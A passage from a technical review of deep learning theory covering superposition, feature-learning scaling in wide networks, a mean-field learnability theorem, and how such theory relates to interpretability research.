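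Computing $E$ exactly is usually too hard, so the approach is to list simple patterns that each layer could follow, estimate $E$ for each combination, and choose the combination with the lowest estimate. A layer can stay lazy, it can remain Gaussian but vary more along a useful direction, or some of its neurons can *specialize*, meaning that they settle on a particular feature.

Take a three-layer network with hidden widths $N_1$ and $N_2$ and a cubic target that depends on one direction among $d$ inputs. If $M$ neurons in the second hidden layer specialize on that direction, they cost about $Md$, and producing the right output from them costs about $N_2/M$. The total is lowest at $M=\sqrt{N_2/d}$, where it is about $\sqrt{N_2d}$. If first-layer neurons specialize on the direction instead, and the whole second layer shifts slightly toward the cubic target, the cost is about $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$.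 A fully lazy network costs $d^3$. For $d=100$ and $N_2=10{,}000$, with constants dropped:

| First-layer width $N_1$ | Fully lazy | First layer specializes | Second layer specializes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 460 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,200 | 1,000 |

Widening the first layer should therefore move specialization to the second, and Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel observed this in trained networks. When they increased both widths in proportion to $d$, the number of examples needed also grew in proportion to $d$, as predicted. For a single attention layer with a cubic target, the method predicts that the number of examples needed grows as the square root of the context length, and this also matched experiments.

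The method can predict whether a network will learn a feature, in which layer and from roughly how much data, but only for features and patterns that someone has already proposed. For modular addition, the researcher would have to supply the cosines. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel note that the method does not yet cover the course of training or several interacting features, as in superposition. They also say they have not worked out how features pass through transformers and general convolutional networks. The method gives a lower bound on the number of training examples needed, which can be uninformative under mean-field scaling, where a network may fit its training examples without learning the target.

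## Superposition: representing more features than there are dimensions

Modular addition uses only a few frequencies, so even a narrow network has room for all of them. A language model has to represent far more features. Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on Llama 3 8B that used 131,000 directions to describe a hidden state of 4,096 dimensions. They chose that number, so it is not a count of the model's interpretable features. But if the true number is anywhere near that, many of the directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and none of the infinite-width limits described so far requires it.

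### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a network small enough to draw. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ interpretable features, most of them zero at any moment. The network compresses the list into $N$ hidden dimensions, with $N$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

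Column $i$ of $W$, written $w_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$. Before the ReLU, the output for that feature is

$$|w_i|^2x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i.$$

The sum in the middle is *interference* from other active features, and it vanishes if all the directions are at right angles.

Take two features and one hidden dimension, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -1$ and no bias. If only the first feature is active, with value 0.7, then $h = 0.7$ and the outputs are 0.7 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is active, $h$ is negative and the outputs are again correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. Values of 0.7 and 0.4 give $h = 0.3$, and the outputs are 0.3 and 0.

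Suppose each of two features is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and that its value when active is uniform between 0 and 1. Sharing one dimension between them gives an expected squared error of $p^2/3$. Reserving the dimension for one feature and always guessing the average for the other gives $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is about 100 times smaller. The ReLU is essential here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that every linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

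With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, Elhage and colleagues found that the feature directions form a regular pentagon. When one feature is active at full strength, its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, receive interference of 0.31, and the ReLU removes the negative interference on the other two. A negative bias can remove the remaining interference, and slightly longer vectors restore the active feature to full strength. However, weak activations then come out too small. With a bias of −0.45, which cancels the interference completely, an activation of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

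In a larger model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues thought this structure might be partly specific to the toy model.

The output depends on $W$ only through the overlaps $w_i\cdot w_j$, which are also, up to a factor of $N$, the entries of the feature kernel for inputs with a single active feature. Superposition in this model is therefore a matter of geometry. A theory written in terms of kernels can in principle describe it, but the way theorists take the infinite-width limit is an obstacle.

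### Why infinite width removes the need for overlap

If the number of features stays fixed while the width grows, every feature eventually gets its own dimension. This happens in all the feature-learning limits of the earlier sections, because they hold the data fixed. The features' directions don't need to be exactly orthogonal, because random directions in $N$ dimensions have overlaps of about $1/\sqrt N$. Interference would therefore fade with width even if training did nothing to reduce it.

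Neurons in such a network can still each respond to several unrelated features. Rotating perpendicular directions mixes the features across neurons without making the directions overlap, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions rather than the neurons.

Adding corrections in powers of $1/N$ does not bring superposition back either. In the toy model with equally common features, the smallest possible average squared overlap is approximately

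$$\frac1N - \frac1n,$$

and it reaches exactly zero at $N = n$. An expansion around infinite width at fixed $n$ starts from the region where the best solution has no interference at all. To keep superposition, a limit must let the number of features grow along with the width.

### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) analyzed the toy model in a limit of this kind in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. The width $N$ and the average number $E$ of features active at once are both large but much smaller than the total number of features $n$. All features are equally common and equally important, and the value of an active feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2.

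The main example has $n = 10{,}000$ and $E = 50$, so each feature is active 0.5% of the time. In narrow trained networks, some features were represented by direction vectors of substantial length, while the rest had vectors of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. The number of represented features grew with width until every feature was represented. Even the narrowest networks represented more than $N$ features, so superposition was present throughout.

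To explain this, Guo and colleagues use what they call a partial random projection approximation. It assumes that $r$ features have vectors of equal length, that the others have none, and that the vectors overlap about as little as the dimensions allow. Interference on a feature is then a sum of many small contributions, which the approximation treats as Gaussian noise. When all features are represented, the loss follows in three steps:

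- With 50 active features, each overlapping a given direction by about $1/\sqrt N$, the noise has variance $\tfrac43E/N$, where 4/3 is the mean square of an active value.
- Inactive features outnumber active ones by about 200 to 1, so the bias has to suppress almost all the noise on them. The best threshold is about $\sqrt{2\ln(n/E)}$ standard deviations, or 3.3 here.
- The threshold also distorts the active features. Longer vectors correct part of this distortion, and a quarter of the squared threshold remains as error.

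Multiplying by the probability $E/n$ that a feature is active gives the average loss per feature:

$$\frac{E}{n}\cdot\frac14\cdot2\ln\frac nE\cdot\frac{4E}{3N} = \frac{2E^2}{3nN}\ln\frac nE.$$

Leaving a feature out costs about $\tfrac43E/n$ at any width. The two losses are equal at a width of about 132, but representing every feature becomes optimal only at twice that width, because each additional feature also creates noise for all the others. For this distribution of values, the critical width is

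$$N^* = E\ln\frac nE \approx 265.$$

Below it, the best fraction of features to represent is $N/N^*$. With losses as a percentage of the loss from representing nothing, the simplified formulas give:

| Width $N$ | Features represented | Loss | Loss if each represented feature had its own dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 2,500 | 88% | 99% |
| 132 | 5,000 | 75% | 99% |
| 265 | 10,000 | 50% | 97% |
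| 530 | 10,000 | 25% | 95% |
| 1,060 | 10,000 | 13% | 89% |

Above the critical width, the loss halves each time the width doubles. Below it, the loss falls slowly because most of the loss comes from features the network leaves out.

Guo and colleagues treat trained networks of width 350 and above as fully representing, so the figure of 265 is somewhat low. The formula assumes that interference is weak compared with the signal, but at width 265 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half the average value of an active feature. Solving the approximation numerically, without that assumption, reproduces the growth of the represented group and the bend in the loss curve. The predicted loss is slightly too high in wide networks, where training produces overlaps between vectors that make large positive interference, the only kind that gets past the ReLU, rarer than in a Gaussian.

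Real features are not equally common. When Guo and colleagues made feature frequencies fall as a power of rank, frequent features got vectors first and took up more of the space, and the critical width rose. The transition was clear only for exponents up to about 1. With an exponent of 2, vector lengths varied continuously, with no boundary between represented features and the rest. Word frequencies have an exponent of about 1, so if the frequencies of interpretable features follow a similar pattern, a language model may not have a sharp transition.

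### The Persian rug

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, had earlier solved a version of the toy model in which $n$ goes to infinity while the ratio $N/n$ and the activity $p$ stay fixed. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, and the product of the two matrices determines the output. As $n$ grew, trained networks treated all features more and more alike. In a network with 512 features, the diagonal entries of the product were all $1.29\pm0.01$, the biases were all $-0.18\pm0.01$, and the off-diagonal entries looked like noise.

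Since the interference at each output is a sum of many such entries, it becomes Gaussian and only its variance matters. The loss then depends only on the diagonal value, the bias and this variance. To test this, Cowsik and colleagues built a matrix by hand that makes the variance as small as possible. Its entries form a regular fractal pattern unlike anything in the trained networks, but it has the same loss.

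When features are independent, the individual overlaps between their directions are therefore arbitrary in this limit. Small models arrange features in pentagons and tetrahedra, but here only the statistics of the directions are predictable, so interpretability researchers can't use the theory to work out which features interfere with each other. Correlated features could make some arrangements better than others, but Cowsik and colleagues leave that case open.

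The loss in Cowsik and colleagues' model scales as $p^2n/N$ up to logarithmic factors, which agrees with the result of Guo and colleagues above the critical width. Below that width, Guo and colleagues find that networks drop some features altogether, whereas Cowsik and colleagues report that differences between features fade at every ratio $N/n$ as the model grows. The results may differ because Cowsik and colleagues use a separate encoder and decoder, while Guo and colleagues use a single matrix for both.

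### Comparison with language models

The predicted $1/N$ loss can be compared with results from real models. Guo and colleagues cite Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), who found that the width-dependent part of the loss in open-source language models fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of $0.91\pm0.04$. Guo and colleagues also cite Sarkar and Deka (2026), who distilled a language model into narrower ones and found that the loss stopped falling at a floor when the width was below a critical value, which scales as $E\log(n/E)$.

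An exponent near 1 is consistent with superposition but could also have other causes. The variance and bias of narrow networks around the feature-learning limit also fall as $1/N$, for reasons unrelated to overlapping features. Families of language models usually grow in depth as well as width, so the effect of width is hard to isolate. Controlled experiments on width have given other exponents, including the 0.52 that Ghosh and colleagues measured in small Llama-style transformers. The floor that Sarkar and Deka found is more specific to the theory, because a general $1/N$ correction would not produce one.

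Taken literally, the formula for the critical width implies that large models are much wider than they need to be to represent all their features. For a million features with 100 active at once, the critical width is about 920, while GPT-3's hidden state has 12,288 dimensions. But both feature counts are assumed rather than measured, and the critical width would be higher if some features occurred more often than others.

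The toy model also takes its features as given and describes only how a layer stores them. Computing with features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe Adler and Shavit's result that, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

The required width also depends on how features are read back. A single linear map that works for every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as $k^2$, whereas reconstruction by sparse optimization needs a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. The toy model's result resembles the one for sparse optimization, but it guarantees only a low average error.

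### Frustrated weights

Superposition is also visible in individual weights. In one example, a two-layer network receives a list of 3,072 numbers, two or three of them equal to one and the rest zero, with a little noise added to each. The network is trained to return the list without the noise. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the list has entries, the weights take only a few distinct values after training on unlimited data. With only 1,024 hidden neurons, the weights still form separate clusters but scatter irregularly within each one.

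The scatter comes from the pattern of which neurons respond to which features. It does not come from a finite sample, since the data are unlimited, or from the task, which treats all features alike. With fewer neurons than features, no pattern makes all the representations perpendicular, and a random one does about as well as any other. Some pairs of features may then share a few more neurons than others, and each weight shifts slightly to compensate for its own set of overlaps.

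Physicists call this *frustration*. The standard example is three magnets at the corners of a triangle, with a force between each pair that pushes them to point in opposite directions. If each magnet can point only up or down, at least two must point the same way.

A heuristic mean-field argument predicts where the clusters lie and suggests that the scatter within them is Gaussian. The experiment matches the coarse structure, but the outer clusters have structure that a Gaussian does not capture. So the distribution of neurons is partly predictable even when individual weights look random.

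This has led to the conjecture that a large language model may consist of many simple circuits that share neurons. The whole model may be far too complicated for mean-field theory, but if a single circuit is simple enough, a few thousand neurons are effectively infinitely many for it. The other circuits affect it mainly by using up shared resources, such as the total size of the weights. Having a smaller share of that total acts like stronger weight decay, which favours rich training. Each circuit might then behave as if it had its own mean-field limit, even under a scaling rule that would make the same circuit lazy if the network learned nothing else.

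If the conjecture holds, theorists could solve small problems such as modular addition and reuse the solutions inside a larger model. It requires the circuits to be nearly independent apart from the resources they share. Circuits that feed into one another would need a joint description.

### Width in proportion to the input or the data

Another group of theories covers networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension. These theories describe which features a network can learn, rather than how it fits the features it already has into its available dimensions.

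Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider a teacher network with $k$ hidden neurons and an input of dimension $d$, with $k$ proportional to $d$. A feature here is the weight vector of one teacher neuron, and its importance is the neuron's output weight $v_i$. They ask how much an ideal Bayesian student could learn from $P$ noisy examples. Feature $i$ is learnable only if

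$$\frac{P}{d}\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon} > \lambda,$$

where $\Delta$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, $\varepsilon$ is the student's own remaining error and $\lambda$ depends on the activation function. The unlearned features act as extra noise through $\varepsilon$, so the condition is self-consistent.

As the amount of data grows, the features become learnable one at a time, in order of importance. When a feature becomes learnable, its overlap with the student's estimate jumps from zero to a substantial value. If the importance of the $i$-th feature falls as $1/i$, the number of learnable features grows as $\sqrt{P/d}$, so learning ten times as many features requires a hundred times as much data. The error falls as $P^{-1/2}$ while features are still being learned and as $P^{-1}$ once they have all been learned.

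Nguyen and Barbier call the number of learnable features the *effective width*. Students trained with Adam came close to the ideal error when their width was near this number. Wider students did worse because they fitted noise along directions that the data could not determine. In the online training of Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, wider networks kept improving.

The derivation is heuristic and covers activation functions such as tanh but not ReLU. The simulations of the Bayesian student started with the learnable features already present, so they test whether the predicted solution is stable but not whether an algorithm would find it. In most of the analysis, the teacher's directions are perpendicular, so learning is limited by the amount of data rather than the number of dimensions. Making width proportional to input size is therefore not enough to produce superposition.

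Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, follow actual gradient descent, though only for two steps. Width, input dimension and number of examples all grow in proportion, and the learning rates of the two steps scale as $N^{\alpha_1}$ and $N^{\alpha_2}$, with both exponents below 1/2. The first step adds at most one learned direction to the random weight matrix. The number of learned directions that can stand out after the second step is

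$$\Big\lfloor\frac{\alpha_2}{1/2-\alpha_1}\Big\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With both exponents at 0.3 this gives one direction, and with both at 0.4 it gives four.

Those directions may or may not be related to the target, depending on the data used for the second step. With fresh examples, the network can pick up only directions along which the target has a linear trend. If the second step reuses the examples from the first, and the learning rates are suitable, the network can also find directions without a linear trend, such as one that enters the target only as a square. Moniri and Hassani hold the output weights fixed during both steps, so the result describes the very start of training. It still shows that what a network learns in this limit can depend on whether it sees an example twice, and not just on the width and the data distribution.

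### Neurons with a single role

All these theories average over many neurons or many features, and the averages become unreliable if the network depends mostly on a few particular neurons. The scaling method of Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel predicts that this can happen. In their three-layer example with 100 inputs, only about ten of the 10,000 neurons in the second hidden layer specialize. If the layer and the input both grow tenfold, the number stays at about ten, now out of 100,000.

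If only about ten neurons in a very wide layer represent a feature, they would barely show up in a histogram of the whole layer, although the output may depend on them almost entirely. An average over 10,000 similar neurons varies by about 1% between random initializations, but an average over ten varies by about 30%, so for this feature the layer behaves like a narrow one. The equation for the distribution of neurons assumes that a fixed share of the neurons fills each role, so it would need a separate term for such a small group.

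Arora and colleagues found sparse neuron-level descriptions in language models, which is evidence against the version of superposition in which a feed-forward layer stores its features along random directions. If it did, every neuron would contribute slightly to thousands of features, and a description in terms of neurons would not be sparse. The random projection approximation is therefore probably a poor model of those neurons.

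Sparse descriptions are compatible with other forms of superposition. In the one-dimensional example, the simplest case of superposition, a single hidden unit describes both features because it is positive for one and negative for the other. A neuron can also respond to several concepts that rarely occur together. If it responds to five concepts, each present independently in 0.1% of tokens, then when one is present, the chance that another is present too is only about 0.4%.

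Neurons with separate roles may even require superposition elsewhere in the model. Each of GPT-3's feed-forward layers has 49,152 neurons, which all write to a hidden state of 12,288 dimensions. If most of those neurons had different roles, their output directions would have to overlap. Much like the toy model's hidden layer, the hidden state has no activation function of its own to favour particular axes, and we can learn little about it from the evidence about feed-forward neurons.

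For infinite-width theory, how many neurons share a role matters more than whether each neuron has one. Suppose researchers train the same architecture at two widths, one twice the other. If each role has twice as many neurons in the wider network, the layer is the kind of population that mean-field theory describes. If the wider network instead has twice as many roles, with a few neurons each, widening the layer has added features, and a limit with a fixed set of features would leave them out. A sparse description in terms of neurons is consistent with either outcome, because it does not show how the number of neurons per role changes with width.

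## Whether infinite and finite networks learn the same functions and mechanisms

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proves a result for one idealized kind of training under the mean-field scaling. An infinitely wide network can learn a target from a reasonable number of examples exactly when some network of moderate width can compute that target. In this setting, then, having unlimited neurons does not let a network learn tasks that are out of reach for every real network. The theorem is about which functions networks learn, and it leaves open whether wide and narrow networks compute them in the same way.

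### What a function costs per neuron

The networks in the theorem are fully connected, have a fixed number of layers and output an average over the last hidden layer. Their inputs are lists of $d$ signs. Learning is Bayesian with a Gaussian prior on the weights, as in Rubin and colleagues' work on modular addition.

Suppose we draw all the weights of a width-$N$ network from the prior. The probability that its mean squared error on a target $y$ is at most $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with width. Vaintrob and Hänni call the rate the *reduced entropy*:

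$$s(y,\varepsilon) = \limsup_{N\to\infty}\; -\frac1N \log \Pr(\text{error} \le \varepsilon).$$

It is the price per neuron, in units of log-probability called nats, of fitting the target by chance.

The linear network with a single input, used earlier for the mean-field limit, has the output $mx$, where $m$ is the average of $aw$ over the neurons. For the target $y=x$, an error of at most 0.01 requires $m$ to be between 0.9 and 1.1. The reduced entropy is then 0.32 nats, so the probability that $m$ falls in this range is roughly $e^{-32}$ at 100 neurons and $e^{-320}$ at 1,000. Under the $1/\sqrt N$ rule, the initial output is already of order one, and its slope falls in the same range about 5% of the time at any width. The negative log-probability per neuron therefore goes to zero as width grows, which fits the lazy limit, where no single neuron has to change noticeably.

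Every target has a finite reduced entropy, because a network with about $2^d$ neurons can memorize the output for each of the $2^d$ possible inputs. The theorem separates targets whose reduced entropy grows polynomially with $d$ (for example, as $d^2$ or $d^5$) from those whose reduced entropy grows faster.

### Four equivalent conditions

For a family of targets, one for each input size $d$, Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the following conditions are equivalent:

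- An infinitely wide network learns the target from a polynomial number of random examples.
- A network of some polynomial width learns it from a polynomial number of random examples.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes it with an error that vanishes as $d$ grows.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial in $d$.

A network with one hidden layer can compute the product of 50 particular inputs out of 100 random signs with about 50 neurons, because the product depends only on how many of the 50 inputs are negative. If the number of relevant inputs stays at half of $d$ as $d$ grows, the theorem guarantees that polynomially many examples are enough. By the counting argument given earlier, a fixed kernel that treats all inputs alike needs about $5\times10^{28}$ examples to explain half the variance at $d=100$.

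However, the theorem covers only the number of examples needed, not the computing time. The data contain enough information to identify the product, but ordinary training may never find it, because gradient descent on a pure product starts with hardly any signal about which inputs matter. Bayesian learning handles both staircases and pure products, so Abbe and colleagues' distinction between them doesn't apply here.

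### Cloning a narrow network, subsampling a wide one

The proof converts networks from one width to another. To make a narrow network wider, replace each neuron with several clones and divide the weights between them. Suppose a hidden layer with two neurons multiplies the incoming activations by the matrix on the left. With two clones of every neuron, the matrix on the right takes its place:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}2&2&1&1\\2&2&1&1\\0&0&-1&-1\\0&0&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

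The narrow layer turns the activations (0.5, 1) into (2, −1). The wide layer turns (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1) into (2, 2, −1, −1), so each clone outputs the same value as its original. The sum of the squared weights is 6 for both matrices and stays at 6 with a thousand clones. Since the prior variance of these weights is $1/N$, a sum of 6 adds $6N/2$ nats to the negative log prior, or 3 nats per neuron at any width.

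The clones do not need exactly these weights. The first neuron in the wide layer could have weights of 1.7 and 0.3 on the first pair of clones instead of 1 and 1, because both clones have the same activation and only the total weight matters. A neuron in the wide layer may have a million incoming weights, but in this example the target constrains only two totals and leaves the rest random. In practice, the clones' activations differ slightly, and the differences can grow from layer to layer, so the totals have to be precise. This precision also adds to the reduced entropy, but the amount added per neuron depends on the width of the original network, not on the number of clones. The reduced entropy is therefore low if a narrow network can compute the target.

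We can also go the other way and shrink a wide network by keeping a random sample of its neurons and scaling up their weights. In the example, keeping one clone from each pair and doubling the weights restores the original matrix. For a general network with one hidden layer, the sample has to reproduce the average of all the neurons' contributions. If each neuron contributes between −1 and 1, a standard bound shows that 1,060 neurons reproduce the output on one input to within 0.1, with 99% probability. About 15,000 neurons are enough for all $2^{100}$ inputs at once, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. A quite small network can therefore match the wide one to within 0.1 on every input.

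### Active and lazy directions

Subsampling is harder in deeper networks because the hidden weights keep a large random part. A neuron in the second hidden layer adds up many random weights, which together shift its preactivation by an amount of order one. If we keep 1% of those weights and rescale them, the shift becomes a different random number, so no small sample can preserve the original shift.

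Vaintrob and Hänni deal with this by splitting each neuron's response to all possible inputs into patterns, the eigenvectors of the feature kernel of the layer below. A pattern's eigenvalue is the variance that random weights give it. Activations are at most 1 in size, so the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, and no more than 100 of them can be 0.01 or larger. The narrow network has to reproduce the patterns above such a cutoff, called *active*, while the construction replaces the remaining *lazy* patterns with fresh random noise.

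The noise cannot be left out. Ten thousand patterns with a variance of 0.00005 each have a combined variance of 0.5. If the active part of a tanh neuron's preactivation is 1, its average activation is 0.76 without this noise and about 0.63 with it. The output therefore depends on the noise's total variance, though hardly at all on which particular noise is used. Vaintrob and Hänni prove that the swap changes the average activation on a given input by at most $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ times how strongly the data pull on the lazy patterns, where $\lambda_0$ is the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff by a factor of 100 makes the bound ten times smaller but may add many active patterns.

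The mean-field scaling is the hardest case for this argument. The network reduces to a kernel method under lazier scalings, where every pattern is lazy, and its random part is weak enough to ignore under richer ones.

The narrow copy also explains why the wide network generalizes. Networks of polynomial width have polynomially many weights, so with enough examples, training error is close to test error for all of them at once. The same is then true of a wide network that agrees with one of them on every input. The target's reduced entropy limits the training error itself. If the target has a reduced entropy of $s$ nats per neuron and learning penalizes error with strength $\beta$ per neuron, the average training error exceeds the achievable level by at most about $s/\beta$.

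### The conditions and how much they exclude

The strongest assumption is that learning is Bayesian. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms reach the Bayesian posterior, and the product of 50 inputs is an example where training can end far from it.

The theorem also requires a bounded activation function, such as tanh, which prevents the network from relying on a single neuron. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, each supplies a ten-thousandth of the output on average. To produce an output of 1 alone, a tanh neuron would need an output weight of 10,000, which carries a penalty of 50 million nats. A ReLU neuron would need only an output weight and an input weight of 100 each, for a penalty of 10,000 nats, or one nat per neuron in the layer. Spreading the task over the whole layer carries a comparable penalty, so a single ReLU neuron might perform a task alone even in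 the infinite-width limit.

The inputs are uniformly random signs, so only finitely many are possible. Text is also discrete but far from uniform. The depth is fixed, and the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to it. If an exponent were twice the depth, for example, a base quantity of 100 would become $10^8$ with two layers and $10^{40}$ with ten. The theorem in its present form is therefore of little use for deep networks. Even with few layers, a polynomial bound can still be large, so the narrow network may need many more neurons or examples than the target seems to require. The proof also does not cover widths between polynomial and infinite, which the paper leaves for a companion paper.

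### Neurons with jobs

Informally, the idea behind the theorem is that each neuron in a layer has one of a limited number of roles. The weight between two neurons in adjacent layers is random, with a distribution that depends only on their roles. The cloned matrix is a simple case, with four neurons and two roles. If the target is a logic circuit, each role could be to compute one gate, and a neuron would take input from the groups that compute the inputs to its gate. Widening the network adds neurons to each role, but the complexity of the task limits the number of roles.

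This picture appeals to interpretability researchers because they could study the list of jobs instead of billions of weights. But it is simpler than the theory, which describes a layer by kernels and a continuous distribution of neurons. In the linear example, training stretches one cloud of neurons into an ellipse without dividing it into separate groups.

Wide and narrow networks may do the same jobs by the same mechanism, but the evidence doesn't settle this. In modular addition, cosines appear both in the mean-field calculation and in small trained networks. The theorem provides some indirect support, because the narrow copy reproduces the active patterns of the sampled neurons in every layer as well as the output, so it probably inherits much of the wide network's mechanism. But the copy is a construction, and a narrow network trained from scratch could find a different solution.

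Suppose the target is the product of four signs, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$. One network computes $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layers and then multiplies them. Another computes $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$ first. The two networks agree on all 16 inputs and, by symmetry, are equally likely under the prior. Flipping the neurons that represent $x_1x_2$ reverses the first network's answer, but the second network has no such neurons. A narrow network might have room for only one pairing, while a wide one could use several in parallel. Vaintrob and Hänni's formalism allows for such cases, since the infinite-width limit can be a mixture of several self-consistent solutions. When it is a mixture, there is no single infinite-width mechanism to compare a finite network with.

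Even in the linear example, networks can learn the same function with different distributions of weights. Gradient descent and Bayesian learning both learn $y = x$ exactly in the mean-field limit. After gradient descent, $a$ and $w$ each have variance 1.41 and their correlation is 0.71. Under the Bayesian posterior, each has variance 1.62 and their correlation is 0.62.

Xodarev (2025), in *Feature Learning in Wide Neural Networks under μP*, claims a theorem that would close part of this gap. According to the theorem, two infinitely wide two-layer networks compute the same function only if their active neurons have the same distribution, apart from trivial symmetries. This is false as stated. Suppose every neuron in one network has the same input weights and an output weight of 1. A second network has the same input weights, but half its neurons have an output weight of 2 and the other half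 have 0. Both networks compute the same function, although their active neurons differ and no symmetry in the theorem relates them. The proof fails where it uses products of neuron outputs, because equality of the two functions only constrains averages. Xodarev also claims that training ends with a finite set of distinct neuron types, but this conflicts with the preprint's own remark that noise in training always leaves a continuous distribution. The preprint therefore does not establish that a network's function determines the distribution of its active neurons, or that μP produces a sparse dictionary of features.

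### What theory can offer interpretability

Simon and colleagues propose the name *learning mechanics* for the theory they expect. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. A third level, which they compare to psychology, covers a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They concede that learning mechanics will be too low-level to explain what a representation means. It would instead test assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted, such as that features are directions, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of a model and that only a few features matter for a given input. It could also explain how mechanisms form during training. In return, interpretability gives theorists specific phenomena to explain, as it has already done with the Fourier features of modular addition.

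Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the paper sceptically but partly retracted the criticism days later in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the neural tangent kernel and had credited μP to one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang. On rereading the literature, Chan found a tradition that had developed over years, from studies of how signals travel through random networks to Tensor Programs, and had made predictions that experiments confirmed. Chan did not endorse Simon and colleagues' larger claim, and still considers a theory that explains why networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features they learn "far from established".

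Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is relevant to the first of these doubts. One of the puzzles Chan cites comes from a 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which showed that ordinary networks can fit random labels perfectly, so a limit on what they can fit cannot explain why they generalize. The theorem offers another explanation for its Bayesian learner, which is that a wide network can fit anything but is strongly biased toward functions with a low reduced entropy. It does not identify which features the network learns.

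A commenter on Chan's post doubted that μP could lead to any deep understanding relevant to safety, because it only sets scales that keep activations stable. Someone replying agreed that safety is probably not its main use, but defended μP as evidence against the view that deep learning theory never produces anything useful. That seems fair for the scaling rule by itself. The equations for the limit it defines describe much more, including how representations change, and any argument that they matter for interpretability has to rest on those predictions.

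The same discussion considered a different starting point, *singular learning theory*, which is Sumio Watanabe's Bayesian theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It measures complexity by how quickly the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed error decreases. If the error is $a^2+b^2$, the area in which it is below $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If the error is $(ab)^2$, the area shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, because $a$ can be large when $b$ is close to zero. The exponent of $\varepsilon$, 1 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, is the *learning coefficient*. Solutions with a lower coefficient gain probability as data accumulate. Simon and colleagues regard researchers who apply this theory to interpretability as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

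Reduced entropy also measures the volume of good parameter settings, but at a fixed error as the network widens. The critics in the discussion argued that in very wide networks, the terms that singular learning theory treats as small may outweigh its leading ones. The linear example supports them:

| Target | Learning coefficient | Reduced entropy as $\varepsilon\to0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $y=x$ | 1/2 | 0.38 nats per neuron |
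| $y=2x$ | 1/2 | 1.09 nats per neuron |

The two targets have the same learning coefficient, but at 10,000 neurons their log priors differ by about 7,100 nats. The learning coefficient's term in the log posterior is the coefficient times the logarithm of the number of examples, which is only 14 nats for a trillion examples. This is one very simple network, and in real ones learning coefficients can differ between solutions. A defender of the theory replied that such expansions often work outside the range where anyone can prove them, so experiments are needed to settle the question. Both approaches also have the problem that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. The defender expects the two approaches to turn out closer than they now appear, but acknowledged that the work to show this has yet to be done.

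Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want theoretical guarantees about what an interpretation leaves out. A larger sparse autoencoder may split a feature for scientists into separate features for Einstein and Turing, and the method provides no way to tell how fine a description has to be before the remaining details stop mattering. Greenspan and colleagues propose to adapt renormalization, a method from physics for removing small-scale detail from a theory while keeping its large-scale predictions. They do not claim that neural networks meet the strict requirements the method has in physics. Vaintrob and Hänni's bound on replacing lazy patterns with noise is roughly this kind of guarantee, because it limits how much the discarded detail could have changed the output. It holds for shallow Bayesian networks, and its patterns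 are eigenvectors of a kernel, which may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.
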